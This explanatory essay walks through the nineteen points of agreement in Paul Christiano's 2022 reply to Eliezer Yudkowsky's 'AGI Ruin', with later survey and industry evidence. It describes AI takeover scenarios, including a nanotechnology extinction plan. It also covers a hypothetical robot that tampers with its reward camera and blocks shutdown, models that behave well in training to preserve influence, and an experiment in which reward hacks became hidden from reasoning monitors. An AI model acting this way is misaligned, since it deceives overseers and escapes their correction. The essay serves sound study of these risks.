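# What Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky agree on: the nineteen shared points in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer"

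## Who are Christiano and Yudkowsky, and how did the list come about?

In June 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Yudkowsky's essay, published two weeks earlier, argued that advanced AI was on course to kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can.) Christiano's reply opens with nineteen numbered points of agreement, followed by twenty-seven of disagreement. Both men work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. They have disagreed for years about how hard that problem is, and Christiano is a leading critic of Yudkowsky, which makes the points he accepts interesting.

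### What the argument is about

In 2021 Christiano told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that by "aligned" he means a system is trying to do what you want it to do. He also calls this intent alignment. Yudkowsky's test in AGI Ruin is much cruder. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't ask for perfect goals or a proof of safety. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". An AI that is trying to take over from humans fails both tests.

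The worry that someone might build such a thing by accident comes from how developers make AI systems. A modern system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers don't set these by hand. They start with random values, run the network on examples and measure how wrong its outputs are. This measure is called the loss, L. They then calculate, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, shift every parameter a little in the helpful direction, and repeat the process many times. Each step of this method, called gradient descent, replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the gradient from a small random batch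 of examples at each step.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works in a similar way, except that the system acts and a reward function scores its actions. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody sets the network's goal directly. Training favours whatever parameters score well in the situations that came up during training, and a network could score well for more than one reason. For example, it might be disposed to help people, or it might be disposed to get high scores and help people because that is currently how to get them. Several of the nineteen points depend on this difference between how well a network scores and why it scores well.

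An existential risk is a risk of extinction or another irreversible loss of humanity's future. Christiano told Filan that he thinks of it as the expected fraction of humanity's potential that we lose, without a sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. He asked Filan to imagine a world where machines do nearly all the important thinking, so that for every human there are ten bad employees who want something else. His default picture of an alignment failure was fairly quiet. Humans would understand less and less of what was going on, like a very rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. If people did push back, he thought it could turn violent, since by default AI systems would be running most of the militaries that mattered.

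That outcome is disempowerment, or AI takeover, in which humans permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they die. Christiano considers it nearly as bad as extinction. He estimated that a complete failure of alignment would destroy close to 100% of humanity's potential, though he called it "not literally as bad probably as a barren earth". But he thinks disempowerment is quite likely and extinction less so.

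### The two authors

Yudkowsky came to the problem first. In 2000 he co-founded the nonprofit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, and its research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe grew largely out of his ideas. In 2009 he started LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate has taken place. He is self-taught and has no university degree. For a long time MIRI's work was mostly mathematical. One problem it worked on was corrigibility, or designing an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off, but MIRI never found a formula that Yudkowsky thought would work. By 2022 he had been warning about AI for two decades, and his tone was getting darker. That April, in a mostly serious post timed for April Fools' Day, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate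 Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Christiano has spent much more of his career at organizations that build and test AI. He studied mathematics at MIT, took a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his official biography as a US government employee, credits him with pioneering work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is meant for tasks where nobody can write down a reward function, such as answering an open question well. People pick the better of two outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Christiano developed this with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI later used it to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT.

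Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment. He was working there when he wrote the nineteen points. He also started a project to test AI companies' models from outside, which became the independent evaluator METR. In April 2024 he joined the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, as its head of AI safety, to design tests of leading models for capabilities that matter to national security. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he is now a senior technical adviser.

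In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is keeping his government post, where he now has to recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

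In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his estimate of the near-term danger that November. The appointment can't have influenced the nineteen points, which he wrote four years earlier, and if anything he has become more worried since.

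### The exchange of June 2022

The two had argued in public before. In late 2021 MIRI published edited conversations in which Yudkowsky debated Christiano, the researcher Richard Ngo and others. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their time on how abruptly AI would go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it, and neither persuaded the other.

Yudkowsky posted AGI Ruin on 5 June 2022. He explained that he had tried and failed several times to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill people, and was publishing "a poorly organized list of individual rants" instead. Most of the argument depends on the third of its 43 items (lethality 3), the "first critical try". He argues that researchers can learn a good deal from weak systems, but that alignment must already work the first time someone runs an AI able to overpower humanity, because if it fails, nobody will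 be around to fix it. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. He therefore doesn't claim that the problem is impossible in principle, but that people have to solve it without such a textbook and without a second attempt.

(Anyone comparing the two texts should use the 2022 forum version of AGI Ruin. MIRI later put a revised one on its own website, with a new introduction and with "pivotal use" in most places where Yudkowsky had written "pivotal act", his term for a single drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Christiano's objections are to pivotal acts.)

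Christiano answered on 19 June. He described his post as partly a response to AGI Ruin, written in the same rambling style and not exhaustive. The agreements come first, most of them a few sentences long. The disagreements are longer and sharper, though he warns that they are "mostly stated without argument". He then gives his overall view that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations, backed by pretty clear arguments, but asserts conclusions much stronger than those arguments support.

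In a comment under the post, a reader praised it but noted that it lacked the urgency of Yudkowsky's essay. Christiano replied that he had begun with the agreements, many of which bear directly on the urgency, partly "so that I wouldn't be misconstrued as arguing that everything is fine". He picked the nineteen points at least in part to show how much alarm he shared before he argued against Yudkowsky's case, so they are not a neutral inventory of everything the two men agree on.

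Christiano seems to have worked through a fair part of the technical common ground for himself before AGI Ruin appeared. In the last disagreement on his list, he says that the essay mainly collects points people had made before. He compares it with ARC's earlier report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to tell you what it knows even when you can't check. By his count, that report describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in AGI Ruin, and about half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's. It is harder to say how independently he reached these views, since the two had been reading and arguing with each other for years.

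Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have ever answered Christiano's post point by point. When Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, commented "Solid contribution, thank you", Yudkowsky replied "Agreed explicitly for the record". He was agreeing that the post was a solid contribution and deserved thanks. He didn't say that Christiano had described his views correctly, or that he accepted any particular one of the nineteen points as worded. Elsewhere in the discussion, another commenter mentioned having written a private list of disagreements with AGI Ruin. Yudkowsky asked why it was private and urged people who think they have solutions to speak up.

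The list is therefore Christiano's account of the common ground, and Yudkowsky has not signed it. For many of the points this hardly matters, because Yudkowsky says much the same thing in AGI Ruin. But readers have to match the points themselves, because Christiano cites lethalities by number (11, 13, 35 and 41) in several of his disagreements and in none of his agreements. He puts the agreements in his own words and usually hedges them, using "good chance" in three of the first seven.

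### Two common misreadings

Agreement 1 is that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". People often summarise the list as saying that AI will certainly cause human extinction, which is a stronger claim, because a good chance isn't a certainty and disempowered people may still be alive. The word "extinction" doesn't occur in the nineteen points. Agreement 11 comes closest to certainty. It says that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future, but only if incredibly powerful unaligned AI systems were already running on a server farm somewhere. In the comments, Christiano put his own probability of losing control in this way nearer to 20% than to 99.99%, and extinction somewhat lower. The confusion is understandable, because AGI Ruin is about everybody dying and people tend to read the two posts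 together.

Agreement 12 is about coordination between governments, but it is also often misread as a claim that AI companies will fail to coordinate with one another. Christiano writes that "don't build powerful AI systems" looks like a difficult policy problem that needs "geopolitical coordination of a kind that has often failed", even where the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller. The confusion may come from lethality 4, in which Yudkowsky also argues that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, and names Facebook's AI lab as one of the actors who won't hold back. A pact among the leading American companies, even one that held, would not be the coordination Christiano has in mind. He also doesn't claim that governments will fail. In his sixth disagreement, he grants that success on this kind of policy would be unusual by historical standards, but he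 gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to humanity surviving at all.

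## What do they agree about the danger and how the world will respond?

Eleven of the nineteen agreements are about the danger, how quickly it could arrive, and how people would respond. Christiano states most of them in two or three sentences, so the reasoning behind them often has to come from AGI Ruin or the discussion under his post.

### An abrupt loss of control

In the second half of Agreement 1, Christiano thinks a deliberate takeover by AI systems is a much more likely way for humanity to fail than people killing themselves with "destructive physical technologies", which presumably include nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. By "deliberately", he means that AI systems would act to gain control and then keep it, not that a faulty system might bring down a power grid.

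In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, and a 15% chance of one from any cause. If progress is slow, the AI figure falls to 2%, and the median expert attributes only about 30% of the total risk to AI. So the experts support Christiano's ranking only if AI advances quickly. The survey is also a loose test of that ranking, because it would count deaths from people using AI as a weapon but not a takeover that left everyone alive.

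In agreement 7 Christiano adds that there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity for resistance. He complains that people keep replacing this with more boring stories that fit what they already believe about the world. He grants that killer robots could speed up a coup, but only slightly, since he thinks less than a year separates a world where AI only does research and development from one where killer robots are everywhere and AI controls everything. Presumably this is because AI systems that can do most research can also design whatever else they need. If he is right, keeping AI out of weapons would delay a coup by months at most. This scenario is more violent than the quiet failure he described to Filan in 2021, though he could consistently think that both are fairly likely.

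In agreement 11, Christiano writes that humanity would almost certainly lose control once incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running. This closely matches lethality 2, where Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent system needs only a modest channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection, to gain overwhelming power. In his example, which MIRI kept in its own edition of AGI Ruin, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what such a system could do.

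Christiano accepts that a system this powerful would win, but he disagrees about how the world gets there. In his second disagreement, he says that by the time any AI can build nanotechnology of this kind, other AI systems will already have killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research.

Events in 2025 and 2026 haven't settled any of these points. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from June 2025, records broad agreement that the AI systems of that time weren't capable enough to cause a loss of control, but no such agreement on how likely a loss of control is in the future.

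### From large impact to a transformed world

Christiano's agreement 10 is that AI will end up wildly superhuman and probably won't meet a strong technological hurdle around human level. Yudkowsky makes the same point in lethality 1, using the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without learning from human games. The example shows that human ability isn't a natural stopping point, but AI may pass it more slowly in messier fields, since Go has exact rules and a clear winner. Yudkowsky also argues that people learn inefficiently. Given about a million equally likely hypotheses, each bit of evidence can rule out at most half of those remaining, so twenty bits could in principle be enough to pick out one. Humans need far more evidence than that, which leaves a lot of room for a better learner.

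Christiano relies more on extrapolating from AI's past progress. He thinks AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years. For example, suppose AI does 1% of the work and its output grows tenfold each year while human output stays the same. Its share would be about 9% after one year, 50% after two and 91% after three. Hardly anyone would notice AI's contribution for most of the time before it reached that level.

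Agreement 8 is about the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the world to transforming it. Christiano expects this to take years rather than decades, with a real chance of months, and thinks the broader intellectual world wildly overestimates how long it will take. In the comments under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he guessed that there was about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which leaves 60% for later dates or never. At least one reader found these timelines hard to reconcile with such a short takeoff, and asked how transformative AI could be both decades and years away.

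Christiano explained that these are two different intervals. He uses "a large impact" to mean something like AI raising GDP by 10%, automating a significant fraction of knowledge work, or making people feel that transformative AI is near. In 2022 he thought AI's impact was still very small by this standard. He uses "a transformed world" to mean a singularity, or an economy that doubles every year or two, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

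Christiano's percentages are for the date of the singularity, while agreement 8 is only about the length of the takeoff, the time between AI's large impact and the singularity. His median date for the singularity is after 2040. If the takeoff lasts three years, his median date for large impact must be after 2037, so in 2022 he could consistently expect fifteen or more fairly ordinary years followed by three extraordinary ones. That would be difficult for governments, because much of the evidence that might persuade them would arrive only as the takeoff begins. Another commenter suggested that if Christiano raised his 15% for 2030 to 50%, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments and fewer useful warnings.

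Some of the best evidence on speed now comes from inside AI companies. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged. The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

AI can do a lot of the work of research without making it much faster. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.33 times as fast (1 divided by 0.75). To double the speed, it would have to do half the work instantly. AI research may also be unusually easy to automate, so other fields could lag behind.

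There is also some evidence against a hurdle at human level. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, so it didn't stall at rough parity. The article also reports that, by METR's measure, the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

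Forecasters seem to have expected slower progress than this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* starts from April 2026, when AI could complete software tasks 1.5 hours long 80% of the time. The median expert expected that length to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. If it also doubles every four months, it would reach eight hours in about ten months. That looks like the underestimate Christiano complained about, although an AI that can finish eight-hour software tasks is still far from transforming the world.

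How short the takeoff is depends a lot on whether AI that improves AI sets off a lasting acceleration. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that such self-improvement now seems plausible and that companies are starting to pursue it, but that we lack clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes. This supports Christiano's remark that humanity isn't prepared for a fast takeoff. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that some systems can already change their own code in ways that make them better at changing it further, but that this doesn't by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

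AI researchers are split as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. This difference is hard to interpret, because company researchers see the strongest systems first but also have more incentive to believe in them.

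By Christiano's definition, the takeoff may only just be starting. AI hasn't raised GDP by anything close to 10%, though many people now feel that transformative AI is near. The evidence so far is consistent with a fast takeoff, but we can't infer much from it about how long the takeoff will last.

### Will there be a fire alarm?

In agreement 2, Christiano says there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophically risky AI until it already poses "a meaningful existential risk per year". He adds that there may be no "fire alarm", Yudkowsky's phrase. Yudkowsky explained it in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) with a psychology experiment in which smoke drifts into a room where a student is filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the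 time.

Yudkowsky thinks the students hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He expected no equivalent signal for AGI, partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Two years before the first aeroplane flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's closing warning that people who won't act without such a signal will, in the best case, act too late to help much, and in the average case not act until it's essentially over.

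Surveys mostly confirm that there was no consensus. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It still seems to be the newest large survey that asked AI researchers for a probability of extinction. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On the question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but a year later it still listed the results as "coming soon".

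Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and results can depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question from an audience at Harvard, most of whom presumably came because the topic interested them. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions gave similar medians, 5% in three cases and 10% in the fourth. This rules out a fluke of wording, but it can't show what the researchers who didn't take part think.

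Opinion has moved since then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Yudkowsky's fire alarm provides this kind of common knowledge. Klainerman notes that in September Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said he personally saw a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

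I would count this against Yudkowsky's version of the claim, though not much against Christiano's. Something like an alarm did go off, but only when Christiano already saw roughly a 10% risk of takeover in the coming year. He had said only that a consensus was unlikely before the yearly risk became meaningful.

### What people worry about instead

Agreements 5 and 6 are about which AI issues get attention. Christiano sees strong social and political pressure to talk about how AI shifts power and shapes existing conflicts. Even when people think about accidents, he says, they turn to risks that sound more realistic and less like science fiction, and that are much less likely to be existential. Yudkowsky calls the first problem "the last derail", a term Christiano's original text described as hyperbolic but on point. A commenter objected that the balance of power could change how well humanity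 copes with AI. Christiano agreed that the balance of power mattered, but still ranked it somewhat below alignment and expected it to get much more attention by default. He conceded that citing Yudkowsky's term may well have been unwise, and later removed it.

Researchers' answers fit this quite well. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analysed 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), while 4.0% named alignment and control and only 3.4% existential risk. This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misuse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, 23.5% put the centralization of power among their top three concerns for 2025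 to 2030, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed took automated AI research very seriously, but even their most frequent concerns were concentrated power and progress made in secret.

The campaigns for the 2026 US midterm elections seem to have followed a similar pattern. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the data centers behind AI had become prominent in major races.

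But the public's worries went well beyond data centers. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported on, around 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many as wanted the government to protect workers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers another poll from that September, taken after warnings from people in the industry.

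The more extreme risk was becoming mainstream news as well. In the same month, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about AI killing humans were increasing after a warning from Anthropic. Ortutay and Sanders describe the risk that AI could evade human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" but now a more pressing concern. Agreement 6 now looks too pessimistic about what people are willing to discuss, though it may be more accurate about what political campaigns focus on.

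### Would a consensus help?

Christiano sees a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way" even if there were a consensus about the risk (agreement 3). His evidence in agreement 13 is COVID, which lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to the challenge of a novel problem with very large stakes. In 2019 he thought the odds were 50-50.

A commenter who had seen governments make decisions from the inside disagreed with the pessimism. He pointed out that early responses to COVID ranged from "highly incompetent" in the US to "quite competent" in Taiwan, and he listed Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland among the other countries that did mostly sensible things at first. He guessed that a good early response was one to two standard deviations better than the median. If competence follows a bell curve, about 2% to 16% of governments would do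 that well. He concluded that there is a decent chance of a somewhat productive response to AI.

Another commenter replied that COVID was the easier problem. Humanity had dealt with pandemics before, masks and closed borders were cheap by comparison, and a virus can't fight back intelligently. The first commenter answered that COVID never threatened states themselves, and in some cases made them stronger, so governments might take AI more seriously. He also thought new regulation was most likely when AI reached human level. Christiano replied that they seemed to be "broadly on the same page" about both the productive response and the regulation. He could agree without retracting his claim, because a good chance of failure is compatible with a decent chance of success.

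I think the comparison leaves out an important difference. Taiwan's response to COVID mostly protected Taiwan, but a country that refuses to build dangerous AI is still in danger if another one builds it. This is why agreement 12, that a policy of not building powerful AI would be difficult, matters so much. In lethality 4, Yudkowsky argues that the necessary chips are everywhere and people keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. He says that if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only gain time, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. But only a few countries have companies at the frontier, so a slowdown might not depend on what the median government does.

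In 2026 the obstacles looked much as Christiano had described them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Anthropic also wants the world to have the option to slow or pause, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. By September the leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Ortutay and Sanders reported that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. A shared belief in the danger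 wouldn't remove that fear, because a government that takes the risk seriously may still not trust its rival to stop.

The US government did act on 12 June 2026, when it suspended access by any foreign national to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This shows that a government can act quickly against a frontier model, but the order was an export control aimed at foreigners and came after the models were released. That is closer to the concern with power and rivalry in agreement 5 than to a plan for keeping AI under control. Shortly before the order, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

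## What do they agree about the technical problem and the research on it?

The other eight agreements are about why alignment is technically hard (14 to 16) and why the people working on it may not solve it in time (4, 9 and 17 to 19). The three technical ones cover a lot and roughly match lethalities 16 to 21.

### A reward that nobody should maximise

In agreement 14, Christiano says there is probably no "physically-implemented reward function" that we'd be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. "Physically-implemented" presumably means that some machine or person has to produce the score. For example, developers who want a clean floor might train an AI using a score from a camera that checks whether the floor looks clean. The AI can then raise its score by changing what the camera shows without changing the floor.

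For example, suppose an AI controls a cleaning robot in a warehouse and earns one point for every hour in which the camera shows a clean floor. Spills are common, so honest cleaning earns about 900 points in 1,000 hours. The AI could instead tape a photo of a clean floor over the lens. This earns only 10 points if the staff notice after ten hours and switch the robot off, but all 1,000 if the AI can keep them from interfering. If the staff manage to stop it with probability p, the photo earns 1,000 − 990p points on average, which is more than honest cleaning earns whenever p is below about 10%.

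So the same reward function favours cleaning for a weak AI and tampering for a strong one, and developers who only watched the weak one would see nothing wrong. For an AI that could overpower its operators, the best-scoring plan includes keeping everyone away from the camera permanently. Yudkowsky makes this point with a webcam in lethality 19, which MIRI kept in its own edition. He argues that we don't know of any function of the webcam's input that guarantees people outside the picture are safe whenever the picture looks right.

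Replacing the camera with a person doesn't solve this, because an AI can also get high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give them (lethality 18). Human raters also make systematic errors that an AI can exploit without dramatic tampering (lethality 20). Christiano makes similar points in a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and adds that an AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts or ways of reasoning so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. RLHF has the same problem, since its scores are predictions of human judgments.

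Christiano is most optimistic about approaches that use reinforcement learning only with a reward function that gets smarter as the AI does. In the warehouse, the staff would get better tools for spotting tampering every time the robot improved, so that p never fell as low as 10%. But the tools would have to keep up with the robot, and the staff would need to be able to trust them, so some of the original problem would remain.

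In a detailed comment under the post, someone who appears to be the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah accepted almost all of Christiano's claims but wasn't sure exactly what this one meant. Shah agreed with it if it meant that an AI could probably always seize the physical process that calculates the reward and make it output the maximum. Christiano seems to mean something broader that includes fooling a rater, which doesn't require seizing that process.

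Another commenter thought that lethality 19 proves too much. People's genes don't contain a description of dogs or friends, yet people reliably come to care about both, and not just about the sensations they cause. Someone replied that this shows a mind can care about things outside its senses, but not that designers know how to make it care about a specific thing they chose. That reply seems to me to limit the objection, though the human case suggests that a mind shaped by rewards needn't end up wanting the rewards themselves.

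### What does training make a system want?

Christiano says much the same in agreement 15. Training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't in general produce an AI that is internally motivated to maximise it. An AI that doesn't care about points has no reason to cover the camera, as in the example for agreement 14, but it may not care about clean floors either.

Yudkowsky's example in lethality 16 is human evolution. For a very long time, natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes. It produced people who want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex, rather than people who consciously try to pass on as many genes as possible, and they use contraception now that they can. Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to do something similar and produce inner misalignment, where a system's goals differ from the objective its developers trained it on.

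Three versions of the warehouse robot show why training might not prevent this. One cares about clean floors, one cares about points, and one wants to run as many copies of itself as possible. The third cleans only because it understands that developers retrain or replace robots with low scores. All three clean equally well while the staff can still stop them. If the loss is already as low as it can go, gradient descent has nothing left to correct, so training leaves their motives unchanged. The robots behave differently only when the staff lose control. Then the one that cares about points covers the camera, and the one that wants copies stops cleaning.

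The second half of agreement 15 is about robots like the third. Christiano thinks that once an AI is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to behave well in training, because a low loss helps it preserve its influence over the world. A less capable system wouldn't do this, because an AI must first understand that it is in training and that its score affects its future. Yudkowsky adds in lethality 17 that we have no general way to put a particular motive into a system, or to check that it is there.

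This doesn't show how likely each motive is. There may be far more motives like the third robot's than like the first's, but gradient descent doesn't select among them at random. In his eighteenth disagreement, Christiano says that animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape the training. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly throughout the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond that range. So he agrees that good scores don't guarantee good motives, but he doesn't accept that training has almost no chance of producing them.

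Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experiment on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by a shortcut its developers didn't intend. The experiment bears on both agreements. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run, separate from Google's production models, training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common during the run, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

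The 61% is a fall in the words associated with hacks, not in the number of hacks. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the change in the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80.

This is decent evidence for the worry behind agreement 14. The model's reasoning rarely mentioned hacking, which is a measurable proxy for not hacking, but the model still hacked, and it did so without seizing control of anything. The result also fits lethality 27 in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky warns that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. It is much weaker evidence for agreement 15. The model may have wanted a high score, or it may just have picked up a habit of leaving out certain words, and we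 can't tell which from these numbers. We also can't tell from one small run how a far more capable system would behave.

### Why facts are easier to learn than niceness

In agreement 16, Christiano says that an AI will learn a good model of its environment and the consequences of its actions more robustly than it will learn something like "generally being nice". Yudkowsky explains why in lethality 21. A false belief leads a system to make wrong predictions, which raises its loss, and training then corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a bad goal as long as the system behaves well in training. Yudkowsky concludes that once an AI's abilities start to carry over to very different situations, they will carry over further than its alignment.

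Training an AI to imitate nice people may not avoid this. Suppose a company collects 1,000 replies to customers from writers who are trying to be nice. In 970 cases they write what a kind and well-informed person would write. In the other 30 they are tired or mistaken, and perhaps tell a customer what he wants to hear. An AI that always replied as a kind and well-informed person would match 970 of the replies, while one that predicted what these particular writers would say, mistakes included, could match all 1,000. The second AI has the lower loss, so SGD favours it. Later, when it gets a question that would have fooled the writers, it gives the mistaken answer they would have given.

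Christiano thinks perfect data wouldn't remove the problem. Both AIs would then match all 1,000 replies, but he still expects an AI to end up imitating the physical process behind the data instead of learning to be nice in general. One reason, which he gives in a footnote, is that an AI that understands the world already has a model of people and can quickly repurpose it to predict their judgments, while it would have to learn niceness separately.

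Shah agreed with the general point, but he wanted to know more about the AI and its training before judging whether it would learn a world model or "just being nice". Even with those details, he expected to stay pretty uncertain. Agreement 16 is only that training produces an accurate picture of the world more reliably than it produces kindness. An AI needs such a picture to help anyone, so learning one doesn't rule out kindness. Christiano thinks many of Yudkowsky's points about how systems behave outside their training are roughly right, but too sloppy to support a conclusion several steps later.

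### Why research might miss the problem

Most technology gets safer because it fails and people fix it. In agreement 9, Christiano argues that alignment may be different, because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it. Nothing will then force anyone to solve it until it is too late, and people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about incentives in the last part of his essay, where he says that the people trying to build AGI put less effort into looking for what might go wrong than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge.

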